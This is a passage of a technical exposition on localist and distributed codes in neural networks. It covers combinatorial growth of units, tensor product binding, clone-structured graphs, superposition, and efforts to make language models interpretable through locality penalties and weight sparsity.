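False positives are less likely when the analyst edits a labeled unit, such as by turning on "has key", because the analyst chooses a single edit in advance instead of searching for a direction that happens to work. When Geiger and colleagues applied their search method to networks with random weights, it achieved nothing in small ones, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Editing a labeled unit can still put a network into a state it has never been in, for example if "lacks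 key" stays on as well. And if training never turned a labeled unit on, its outgoing weights may be arbitrary, like the weight of 2 on the dormant h₂, so turning it on might have an effect unrelated to its label.

Labeling units doesn't reveal variables that nobody listed. A fully hand-built model like Cooper and Shallice's lacks such a variable and can't respond to it. A network that learns can store it in the hidden layer while the labeled units appear to represent everything the network uses. For example, the Goal Circuit network's sugar routine depended on the bowl being closed, which none of its goal units showed.

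## What happens to localist codes when inputs become complex

The Goal Circuit network had no labeled unit for whether the sugar bowl was open. A designer could add that variable, but in a one-hot state code it would double the number of units, since every situation would need one unit for the bowl open and another for the bowl closed. Ten such variables would multiply the number of units by 1,024.

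### How quickly the units multiply

A task with k variables, each with v possible values, has v^k situations. The table shows how many units each code needs to represent them.

| Code | Units | Ten four-valued variables | Tower of Hanoi, ten disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot state code | v^k | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |
| Factored localist code | vk | 40 | 30 |
| Binary code | about k log₂ v | 20 | 20 |
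| One unit per pair of situations | v^(2k) | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 billion |

In the Tower of Hanoi each disk is a variable, and its value is one of the three pegs. Disks on the same peg always lie in order of size, so n disks have 3^n arrangements.

GOLSA's transition layers follow the last row, which has more units than necessary. With ten disks, the rules allow only 177,144 transitions, about three per arrangement, so more than 99.99% of the 3.5 billion units would never be active. The planner that Jordan and colleagues built instead has a unit for each action in each situation, and the connections between these units store where each action leads. A disk can move from one peg to another in six ways, so this design would need 6 × 59,049 = 354,294 units. This avoids squaring the number of arrangements, but the number of units still grows exponentially, tripling with each extra disk.

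Learning takes longer too. An agent that met a new situation every second would need 12 days to see all 1,048,576 of them once, and GOLSA would also have to try the actions available in each one.

### Why a factored code doesn't solve the problem

A factored code needs only 40 units to represent ten four-valued variables, and an observer can read each one. But GOLSA plans by spreading activation backward from its goal, which requires a unit for each whole situation.

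Suppose four rooms lie in a row. The door between rooms 3 and 4 opens only with a key, which is in room 1. A robot is in room 2 without the key, and its goal is room 4. With one unit per situation, activation spreads from "room 4, has key" back through rooms 3, 2 and 1 with the key, and then through rooms 1, 2 and 3 without it. If activation starts at 1 and halves at each step, it is 1/16 at "room 1, lacks key" and only 1/64 at "room 3, lacks key". The robot therefore goes to room 1 and fetches the key.

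In a factored code, the "room 4" unit would excite "room 3" and "has key", the two conditions for getting through the door. "Room 3" would have a value of 1/2, and "room 1", which is useful only because the key is there, would have 1/4, so the robot would walk to room 3 and stop at the locked door. Going to room 3 would be right if the robot had the key, but the single "room 3" unit can't have different values with and without the key.

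A planner can still use a factored code if it considers one situation at a time, as in the tree search that Zarr and Brown propose.

### Which property belongs to which object

When a situation contains several objects, a factored code also runs into the binding problem described earlier. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a red apple and a green pear, which turn on the same units as a green apple and a red pear.

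A localist code can show which features belong together by using a unit for each combination, such as "red apple". If each object has ten features with four possible values each, that takes 1,048,576 units. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) discusses an alternative based on timing, in which units that represent the same object fire together. "Red" and "apple" would fire at one moment and "green" and "pear" at the next. This needs no extra units, but an observer who sees only each unit's average activation can't tell which color goes with which fruit.

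A designer can also give each object its own set of units, much as Cooper and Shallice gave each object on the breakfast tray a separate activation for each role. Five sets of 40 units would cover five objects, and each unit would keep a clear label. But something has to assign each object to a set, and there is no set for a sixth object. What a network learns about an apple in the first set won't apply to an apple in the second unless the designer makes the sets share their weights.

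### Binding by multiplication

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more general method in 1990, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) gives the example "Mary gave the book to John", in which Mary fills the role of giver, John the receiver and the book the thing given.

For the fruit, the objects can be the roles and the colors the fillers. Each has a vector:

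apple = (0.6, 0.8), pear = (0.8, −0.6), red = (1, 1), green = (1, −1).

To bind red to the apple, the network multiplies each number in "red" by each number in "apple", which gives a grid of four products. It does the same for the green pear and adds the two grids.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Green pear | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| Sum: red apple and green pear | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 |
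| For comparison: green apple and red pear | 1.4, 0.2 | 0.2, −1.4 |

The two scenes now have different patterns. To find the color of the apple in the first scene, an observer multiplies each row of the sum by the apple vector and adds the products:

1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.

The result is (1, 1), which is red. The same calculation with the pear vector gives (1, −1), which is green. In general, if fᵢ is the filler of role rᵢ, the representation is the sum of the products fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ. An observer can recover every filler exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

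None of the four numbers in the sum stands for a color or a fruit, so the observer needs the role vectors to decode the sum. If the designer uses one-hot vectors for both roles and fillers, each number stands for one pairing, such as "red apple", and the observer can read it directly. The localist code with a unit for each pairing is therefore a special case of the tensor product.

The number of units is the length of the filler vector times the length of the role vector. Each level of nesting, such as a clause within a clause, multiplies that number again. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites an estimate by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that five levels would take about ten million units. For comparison, vectors of length 25 at each of five levels would give 25⁵, or about 9.8 million.

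Some operations are more compact than the tensor product because their result is only as long as each input vector. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) tested two of them, elementwise multiplication and circular convolution, as descriptions of what a trained network does. Neither worked at the vector lengths that were enough for the tensor product. At a length of 60, elementwise multiplication worked about as well as the tensor product, but circular convolution did so for only one of two suitable ways of assigning roles.

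Greff and colleagues argued from neural networks' frequent failure to generalize systematically that they don't learn to handle symbols merely as a byproduct of training. More recent evidence suggests that they do. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted tensor products to the internal vectors of several small networks and seven language models. When they replaced the original vectors with the fitted ones, the networks behaved almost as before. The researchers could also edit a binding. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

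The fitted formula also worked for pairings missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. If the networks had a separate, unrelated feature for each pairing, there would be no basis for predicting the missing ones, so these networks apparently combine words and roles systematically. The researchers still had to propose the roles, as analysts have to propose the variables in distributed alignment search.

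### Similar situations and values in between

In a one-hot code, any two situations are the same distance apart, √2. A kitchen with one cup on the table is as far from a kitchen with two cups as it is from the garden, so these codes generalize poorly.

Ferrone and Zanzotto give an example of a distributed code that counts the vowels, consonants and other characters in each symbol. It needs only three numbers for a vocabulary of any size, and it makes "mouse" more similar to "cat" than to "a". Shared features like these help a network generalize only if the code still separates the symbols that the network needs to tell apart. This code gives an opening and a closing bracket the same vector, (0, 0, 1), so a network that received only this code could not distinguish them.

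Continuous quantities cause a different problem, because a designer has to cut them into cells before giving them units. For a robot arm with six joints that each turn through 360 degrees, cells of 10 degrees give 36⁶ combinations, or about 2.2 billion. Two nearly identical positions get different units if they fall on either side of a boundary, while positions almost 10 degrees apart can share one.

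One localist response to complex inputs is coarse coding, which uses large, overlapping zones and which Hinton and colleagues favored for its precision. Jordan and colleagues point out that it also makes a map easier to learn. When an agent walks from one zone into the next, the units for both zones are active for a while, so a simple rule that links units active at the same time can connect them. GOLSA, by contrast, needs extra layers to store the previous place.

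Of the planning models reviewed, the two that used overlapping zones explained the least about the rest of the planning process. One didn't represent which actions cause which moves, the other didn't show how the map forms, and neither used neurons to turn the finished plan into an action. Coarse coding is also somewhat harder to read. A single unit still shows the agent's approximate location, but an observer needs several units to find its exact location, and an operator needs several to specify an exact goal.

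### Places that look the same

An agent that relies on its senses can't see whether there is sugar in the coffee, so it has to work that out from what happened before.

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) gives each observation several units, called clones. Suppose an agent has experienced the sequences A-C-E and B-C-D. With a single unit for C, the agent can't tell whether E or D comes next. With two clones of C, one can follow A and lead to E, and the other can follow B and lead to D.

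The designer sets the number of clones, and training determines what each one represents. The connections store the probability that a given action leads from one clone to another. Training repeats two steps:

1. Using the current probabilities, the model estimates which clone was active at each moment, given the observations and actions before and after it.
2. It recalculates the probabilities from those estimates.

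George and colleagues tested this on a simulated room with 48 places and only four colors, so on average about 12 places shared each color. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the model had recovered the layout without being told where it was or which direction each action moved it. It also mapped an empty 6-by-8 room, where only the places near the walls looked different from one another. In a 9-by-11 room, it failed to distinguish a few places in the middle.

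In another test, the model explored two rooms separately. The rooms shared a corner of 3 by 3 places, and the first room had a second patch that looked identical to that corner. The model joined the rooms at the shared corner and kept the other patch separate, so it could plan a route between the rooms even though it had never experienced one. When it started in the shared corner, the clones for both patches were active. Once it stepped outside, only the correct set stayed active. An observer could therefore read the model's estimate of its location from the active clones and see when that estimate was uncertain.

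However, the designer knows only which color each clone represents, because training determines which place it represents. An observer has to identify the place by comparing the learned graph with a map of the room or by recording where each clone is active. After that, the model is about as easy to read and edit as GOLSA. An operator can set the goal to a particular clone or to any place with a certain observation, and the model works out the actions needed to reach it. When an obstacle blocked the planned path, the model found another.

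The clones can also represent history. A rat that runs four identical laps before getting a reward has to keep track of which lap it is on, and the model learned a separate clone for each position on each lap. It could represent the invisible sugar in the same way, with one clone for "brown liquid, sugar added" and another for "brown liquid, no sugar". But the number of clones can again grow exponentially, here with the number of hidden facts the agent has to remember about what it has done. If ten such facts mattered independently, a single view could need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clones.

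George and colleagues reused a model's map in a new room with the same layout but different observations. They kept the connections between clones and erased the links from clones to observations. After 20 steps along the edge of the new room, the model found a shortcut through places it had never visited. This shows that a localist map can transfer its structure, but the experimenters chose which part to keep and supplied a room with a matching layout.

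When the links between units and observations stay fixed, a model that has learned a room with colors 1 to 4 must use different units for a room with colors 5 to 8, so it can't share what it learned (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*). Dedieu and colleagues also note that with M clones for each of E observations, the connections can need memory proportional to M²E². A model with 100 clones for each of 1,000 observations would have 100,000 units and up to 10 billion connections for each action. In practice, it can omit the connections between observations that never follow one another.

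### From raw images to units

Even with clones, a person or another system must identify which observation has occurred. A color name is easy to assign to a unit, but a camera rarely records exactly the same image twice, and a person can phrase one instruction in many ways. There are too many possible images and sentences to give each its own unit, so many different inputs have to map to the same unit.

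A network has to divide its raw input into meaningful things, and what counts as a thing depends on the task. Greff and colleagues call this part of the problem segregation. They also describe a common hybrid design in which a neural network turns raw data into symbols and a separate system reasons with them. The reasoning can be entirely readable even though the step that produces the symbols is not.

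Dedieu and colleagues tried to get readable units from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They made it compress its record of past observations and actions into one of 1,000 discrete codes before predicting what came next, then counted which codes followed one another and built a map from the counts. In rooms of 15 by 20 places with four colors, they tested whether each model could find a route between two places that was shorter than the agent's random walk. The model with codes succeeded in 99.55% of cases, and its routes were as short as possible. A plain transformer succeeded in about 30%, with routes about 17 times longer than necessary. Part of this gap comes from the planning methods, because the plain transformer tried random routes while the other model passed its map to a standard shortest-path program.

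A version trained to predict only the next observation was right 98.94% of the time but found better routes in only 6.61% of cases. Its map merged places whose neighbors looked identical, which created shortcuts that didn't exist. Predicting three steps ahead fixed this, because the surroundings farther away from such places often differ.

The same method worked in simulated 3D rooms, where a separate program first sorted the camera images into 128 categories. On artificial text from five hidden sources, the codes formed five clusters that matched the sources.

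Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) object in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* that the map in this approach comes from a separate analysis and that the transformer's own working representation remains dense. An observer can read the map but can't assume the transformer uses it to make predictions.

Nikzad and colleagues therefore trained the image network and a clone graph together. Each place in their simulated worlds had a digit, and the agent saw a new handwritten image of that digit on every visit. The image network turned the image into a vector and selected the closest of 4 to 10 learned code vectors. The clone graph used that choice as its observation, and the clone graph's errors helped train the image network. The researchers had to balance the two parts carefully, because otherwise the image network tended to give every digit the same code.

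The method found every real connection between places in four worlds, the largest with 87 places. But the learned weights also contained many false connections, which would look like passages through solid walls to someone who inspected only the weights. Of the connections with a probability above 0.01, only 16 to 44% were real. Counting only those that the model's reconstructed path used in more than 0.2% of steps raised this share to between 95 and 100%.

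In a system like this, an observer can read the map but not the image network. If the image network misclassifies a 7 as a 1, the wrong clone becomes active and the agent misjudges where it is. An observer could read the mistaken location and trace the resulting plan, but would need methods such as probes to find out why the network made the error. A household robot could make a similar error by activating "floor dry" when it sees wet paint.

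### Plans too long for a fading signal

The shortest solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi can take 1,023 moves. A goal signal that halved at every step would reach the starting arrangement at about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of its original strength.

Jordan and colleagues use the timing of the signal instead of its strength. A wave of activity starts at the goal and travels backward through the map, one action per time step, without fading. The shortest route has the fewest actions, so the wave arrives along it first. The first unit to become active for the agent's current place represents the best action.

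As a result, an observer needs to know when each unit became active, even though the labels are still accurate. In GOLSA, the height of the gradient shows roughly how close a place is to the goal, but here a high activation shows only that the wave has arrived. Partway through planning, many units are active, and most of them stand for actions that would take the agent in the wrong direction. In one example, an observer could read the correct action for the agent's place only at time step 6. The wave had not arrived at step 3, and it had moved on by step 11.

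The wave still takes longer to cross a larger map, so Jordan and colleagues added a second level of units for familiar sequences of actions. When the wave reaches the last action in a sequence, the sequence unit activates all the others at once, which takes two time steps however long the sequence is. A route of 12 actions made up of three familiar sequences of four would take 6 time steps instead of 12.

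Jordan and colleagues compared planners with and without sequence units in grid worlds of up to 20 by 20 places. On routes of about ten steps, the sequence units reduced total planning time by roughly 40 to 60%. Planning time grew in proportion to the route's length with sequence units, but with the square of the length without them, because the model then had to plan again after every move. These worlds are small, and Jordan and colleagues say their code doesn't scale well beyond 20 by 20 places.

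The sequence units also gave the model a habit. When two gates led to the goal by equally long routes, the model usually chose the gate for which it had sequences. An observer could explain this preference by pointing to the active sequence units, which is much easier than finding the source of a habit in the hidden layer of the coffee network.

A clone graph can form a hierarchy too. George and colleagues trained one in a maze of 16 rooms and clustered the graph with a standard method. No cluster crossed a room boundary, and clustering again revealed four larger groups of rooms. The model planned routes first over the groups, then over the rooms, and then over individual places. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) likewise places a learned level of schemas above a clone graph, which maps 105 locations with only six tile colors.

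All these hierarchies shorten the search for a plan, but they keep the detailed map and add units to it. A planner saves units only if it can leave out some of the detail. An earlier model merged similar places into a second, coarser map, which extended the reach of a fading goal signal. Jordan and colleagues had trouble with a similar scheme in their early experiments. They warn that the extra activity from a coarse map can create a false peak that traps the agent away from the goal.

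### Adding units only when they are needed

A localist can also reply that most of the million possible situations will never occur. The shortest solution to the ten-disk puzzle passes through at most 1,024 of its 59,049 arrangements, so an agent that added a unit for each new arrangement it met could solve the puzzle with far fewer units than the full code requires, although it would need to explore more than those 1,024 arrangements to find the solution.

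*Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* describes an agent that extends its map as it explores, and compares it with a clone graph in environments of 7 to 23 rooms. Nikzad and colleagues' model fixes the number of clones before training, and they consider this kind of growth its most immediate open problem. In one of their worlds, where 16 places showed the same digit, they gave that digit 20 clones by hand and the others 4. This reduced the total from 201 units to 57 without losing any real connections.

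An agent that adds its own units has to decide when a situation is new, a problem Plaut and McClelland raised with the misspelled word "ANTARTICA". If it adds a unit for every unfamiliar image, it will soon have thousands for the same kitchen, but if it adds too few, it will treat sweetened and unsweetened coffee as the same. Clone graphs show that the sequence of events can help, since two identical views need separate units only if they lead to different futures.

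Adding a unit only when the robot meets a new situation also limits which goals an operator can choose. If the robot has never seen a clean kitchen with an open window, it has no unit for that combination. In a factored code, the operator can still turn on "kitchen clean" and "window open" together.

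## Whether trained networks form readable units, and what it costs to make them do so

Training sometimes produces readable units, so a robot's designers could hope for that instead of listing the units in advance. A network that has to keep several items active at once benefits from using a separate unit for each, which stops them from blending. But an ordinary hidden layer has a fixed number of units, so if there are more items than units, some items have to share.

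### Several words at once

Suppose a robot has to remember two things to fetch, and its hidden layer represents a cup as 1100, a spoon as 0011, sugar as 1010 and milk as 0101. Each pattern is clear on its own, but cup and spoon add up to 1111, and so do sugar and milk, so the robot can't tell from the activations which pair to fetch. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe. With one unit for each item, cup and spoon together would be 1100, and sugar and milk would be 0011.

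Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argued that this problem helps explain why some neurons in the cortex respond so selectively. They trained a recurrent network to represent several words at once over the same units. The network developed units for single letters and single words, and more of them when it had to represent more words.

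A follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), compared four training conditions. Each network had 200 hidden units and used three-letter words, with ten options for each position, for 1,000 possible words. Some networks repeated one word at a time, and others recalled lists of up to nine words in order. A unit's selectivity for a letter was its lowest activation for any word with the letter minus its highest activation for any word without it, and a perfect detector scores 1.

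| Training | Vocabulary | Units with selectivity above 0.1 | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 words | None | 81% |
| One word at a time | 300 words | None | 100% |
| Lists | 30 words | None | Very poor |
| Lists | 300 words | 33, covering 23 of the 30 letters | Excellent |

Five repetitions gave the same pattern. All the networks had one unit per letter in their input and output layers, so that coding can't explain why only one condition produced letter units between those layers.

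The superposition catastrophe can't be the whole explanation either, because the network trained on lists from 30 words faced it too. Bowers and colleagues suggest that this network resolved ambiguous blends by favoring familiar words, which made it fail on new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit each blend for that to work, so the network had to separate the letters.

The letter units also helped the network generalize, an ability psychologists usually credit to distributed codes. But each word was still a pattern over three letters. This factored localist code handled new words for the same reason that the robot's factored code handled new rooms.

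The researchers then removed the letter units one at a time. On average, the network failed on about a quarter of the words containing the missing unit's letter and on almost none of the others. But a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of whether it was necessary. Of two units for "i", the one with a selectivity of 0.42 was necessary for every word with an "i", while the one with 0.99 was necessary for none. The first may have backed up the second, but removing the only unit for "x" also caused no failures on words with that letter. A unit can therefore be almost perfectly selective for a letter and still be a poor choice for editing how the network handles that letter.

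### More features than units

The opposite pressure appears in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. It shows how a network can benefit from superposition, which fits extra features into its units by giving them overlapping directions. The model compresses a list of features x into a smaller number of hidden activations, Wx, and tries to reconstruct the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

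ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training reduces the weighted error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A feature is sparse if it is usually 0.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden unit. With W = (1, 0), the unit represents only the first feature, and the second is lost. With W = (1, −1), the unit's activation is x₁ − x₂, so a positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second. The model reconstructs either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. If both occur with a value of 0.8, the activation is 0, the same as when neither occurs, which is an example of the superposition catastrophe.

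The better choice depends on how often that happens. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If both features matter equally, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 when the first has its own unit and b supplies the best constant guess for the other, and p²/3 when they share the unit with b = 0.

| Probability that each feature is present | Loss with an own unit | Loss with a shared unit |
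|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7 (about 57%), or below 16% if the second feature is only a tenth as important. In a larger version with five features and two hidden dimensions, the model represented only the two most important features when features were dense, but more of them when features were sparse.

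A robot rarely encounters wet paint or broken glass, so training might well lead the network to use one unit for both. An observer could learn to read that unit in nearly every situation, but in a room with both hazards it might show neither.

Even a feature that doesn't share its direction with others may not have its own unit. The toy model's output depends only on WᵀW, which stays the same if the hidden layer is rotated, so training doesn't favor lining features up with units. The robot's rotated binary code has this problem without any superposition, because it stores four variables in four units. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Adding more units would reduce superposition without lining the features up with units.

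### Selective units without being asked for

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) measured how often readable units appear when a network handles only one input at a time. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 500-bit strings into ten classes. The strings in a class shared a block of 50 ones and were otherwise random. The researchers counted a hidden unit as a local code if its activations for one class didn't overlap with its activations for any other class.

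All the networks classified perfectly, but usually only 0 to 10% of their hidden units were local codes. Local codes were more common when the classes had fewer examples or when the random parts of the strings contained few 1s. Switching off about 40% of the bits in each shared block at random eliminated the local codes.

Giving each class its own output unit also drastically reduced the number of local codes in the hidden layer. Gale and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few local codes and doesn't form more when the output layer already has them. So labeling a network's outputs, as in the coffee-making networks, may make its hidden layer harder to read.

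Training with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units, had the opposite effect, but only when the dropout rate was very high. The average number of local codes was 18 without dropout, 21 with half the units switched off and 74 with 90% switched off. Switching off units removes part of the information in a distributed pattern, but a local code with a few duplicates is fairly likely to survive intact.

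These inputs were synthetic, and each class had an obvious shared feature for a unit to detect. Results from small language models trained on children's stories suggest that readable neurons are also uncommon in ordinary training on text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, had another language model describe what activates each of 100 neurons, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. In three ordinary networks of different widths, the predictions were right 57 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

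Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, argues that standard feed-forward networks can't keep several concepts active at once. If so, the pressure that produced letter units in the recurrent networks may never arise in them.

### A dial that localizes attention

Training seldom produces readable units by itself, so researchers have tried to force it to. Diederich's "locality dial" sets how localist a language model should be. It acts on attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much information each word draws from the other words in the text. An attention head gives each of these words a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

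Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs*, divides the input into blocks and adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = task loss + Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢ(‖W_Q,i‖ + ‖W_K,i‖) + β‖W_V‖².

W_Q and W_K determine which words a head attends to, and W_V determines what it copies from them. The subscript i marks the part of a matrix that belongs to block i. The adjustable setting αᵢ can differ between heads, and a high value should push most of these parts to zero, so that each head attends within a single block.

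The paper offers a proof that this happens once αᵢ exceeds a threshold proportional to e^(−δ/τ)/τ. The temperature τ controls how sharply attention favors high scores, and δ is the margin by which the correct block's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong block. The proof assumes that this margin exists. With the suggested values of δ = 2 and τ = 0.1, a word in a wrong block gets at most e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, of the weight of a word in the correct one. This follows from the margin whatever the penalty, so the proof assumes much of what it is meant to show.

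Diederich's first experiments in *AILA* used Wikipedia text and a two-layer network with 23 million parameters. Entropy measures how widely attention spreads, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Lower loss and perplexity are better.

| Dial | Attention entropy | Test loss | Perplexity | Next word correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (localist) | 5.36 bits | 2.14 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
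| 0.8 | 7.01 bits | 2.28 | 9.81 | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.14 bits | 1.54 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
| 0.4 | 7.17 bits | 1.54 | 4.67 | 84.9% |
| 0 (distributed) | 7.18 bits | 1.54 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

Setting the dial to 0.6, which Diederich recommends as a way to improve interpretability without hurting performance, has almost no effect. Attention is nearly as spread out as at 0, and the difference in perplexity is far smaller than the variation between training runs. Attention became much more concentrated only at 1.0, where perplexity nearly doubled.

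The blocks were also only consecutive groups of five words, so we can learn little about meaning from attention within a block. A score of 84% is surprisingly high for such a small network predicting the next word of an encyclopedia. The setup may have made the task too easy, for example by leaking information about the next word into the input.

*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) further trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a book by Diederich. A program placed block boundaries where neighboring words differed most in meaning, as measured by a language model's internal vectors. In most versions, the penalty grew from the first layer to the last in proportion to a power of the layer's number. Fidelity is meant to measure the share of attention that stays within the blocks. The last two columns give each version's increase in perplexity and gain in fidelity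 as percentages of those in the version with the same penalty in every layer.

| Penalty | Perplexity | Fidelity | Share of cost | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.51 | 0.119 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth power | 7.84 | 0.194 | 19% | 19% |
| Third power | 7.92 | 0.363 | 24% | 63% |
| Linear | 8.28 | 0.432 | 44% | 80% |
| Same in every layer | 9.25 | 0.509 | 100% | 100% |

Diederich calls the fifth-power version optimal because its perplexity is only 4.4% above the ordinary model's. But its fidelity of 0.194 means that about four fifths of its attention doesn't respect the blocks, and it achieves only 19% of the fidelity gain with 19% of the perplexity increase. The third-power version offers a much better tradeoff. Diederich interprets the low fidelity as useful flexibility, with the blocks serving as guidance. That flexibility may help the model predict words, but it makes the blocks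 unreliable for interpreting what the model is doing.

Diederich acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people understand these models better. The models also aren't localist in the sense used for the robot. Even perfect fidelity would show only where a head gets its information, and the hidden units could still represent that information as a distributed pattern.

*Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) proposes adding blocks during training. The model would group words on which attention remains too spread out, and give the group its own block if this reduced the spread by more than the penalty for adding a block. This is a possible rule for when a network should add a unit. Diederich argues that the process must eventually stop. A block formed this way has no label until someone works out what its words have in common.

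### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a network's connections simpler. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

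To measure the result, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of neurons and other small components, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the model did much worse on the task.

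One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One unit becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

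The second unit works like the shared unit in the toy model. It represents two features with opposite signs, and this causes no confusion because a quotation mark can't be both single and double.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One of its units detects opening brackets, and the circuit averages that unit's value over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the lists are nested. Gao and colleagues realized that this average must shrink as a list gets longer, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is stronger evidence for their account of the circuit than a plausible set of labels. The failure also showed that the "nesting depth" label holds only for lists of similar length.

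Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, so added size can make up for some of the loss. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this limit as a challenge and says the method needs much more computing power than ordinary training.

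On complex tasks, some concepts were also spread over several nodes that did other things as well. The researchers fully explained three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. They suggest using a sparse model to interpret a dense one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark unit in a sparse model and translated the change into a four-layer dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second edit, to a unit that affects whether a line of code ends in a colon, had a weaker effect. If this works at scale, an engineer could study one important behavior, such as deception, without rebuilding the whole model.

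### Whether the small circuits are real

Searching for a small circuit can create one that the model doesn't use, just as searching for a direction can find an edit that works for the wrong reason. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, although on one of the three tasks the difference was slight and appeared in only some of the models.

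Drori then looked for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," had to continue with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten. Some nodes also responded to different inputs in the extracted circuit than in the complete model. For example, one responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the complete model.

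The clearest failure came from sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples that Drori used to find circuits, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the gender opposite to the second name's. The complete model chose the right pronoun in 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender, so it must have used the first name, but the search often found a circuit that used only the second.

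Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made these problems worse. With averages instead, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed around 100 nodes. Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism because Gao and colleagues used it to predict the full model's behavior on new inputs. But circuit size alone is a poor measure of how well we understand a model.

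Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those passages. On new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. They counted the weight as interpretable if this recovered at least 75% of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

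| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Sparse training greatly increased the share of weights with a reliable short rule, to about a quarter among the weights with the biggest effects. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no such rule. Weight sparsity also doesn't help in every kind of network. In vision models, it has reduced the connections in circuits by a factor of about 2.5 without consistently making individual neurons more selective.

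### Allowing only a few active neurons

A designer can also leave the connections dense and limit how many neurons are active. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model of this kind on children's stories. Each of its wide layers has 8,192 neurons, and for every word the model sets all but the eight most active to zero. Each neuron can specialize because there are so many of them and so few are active at once.

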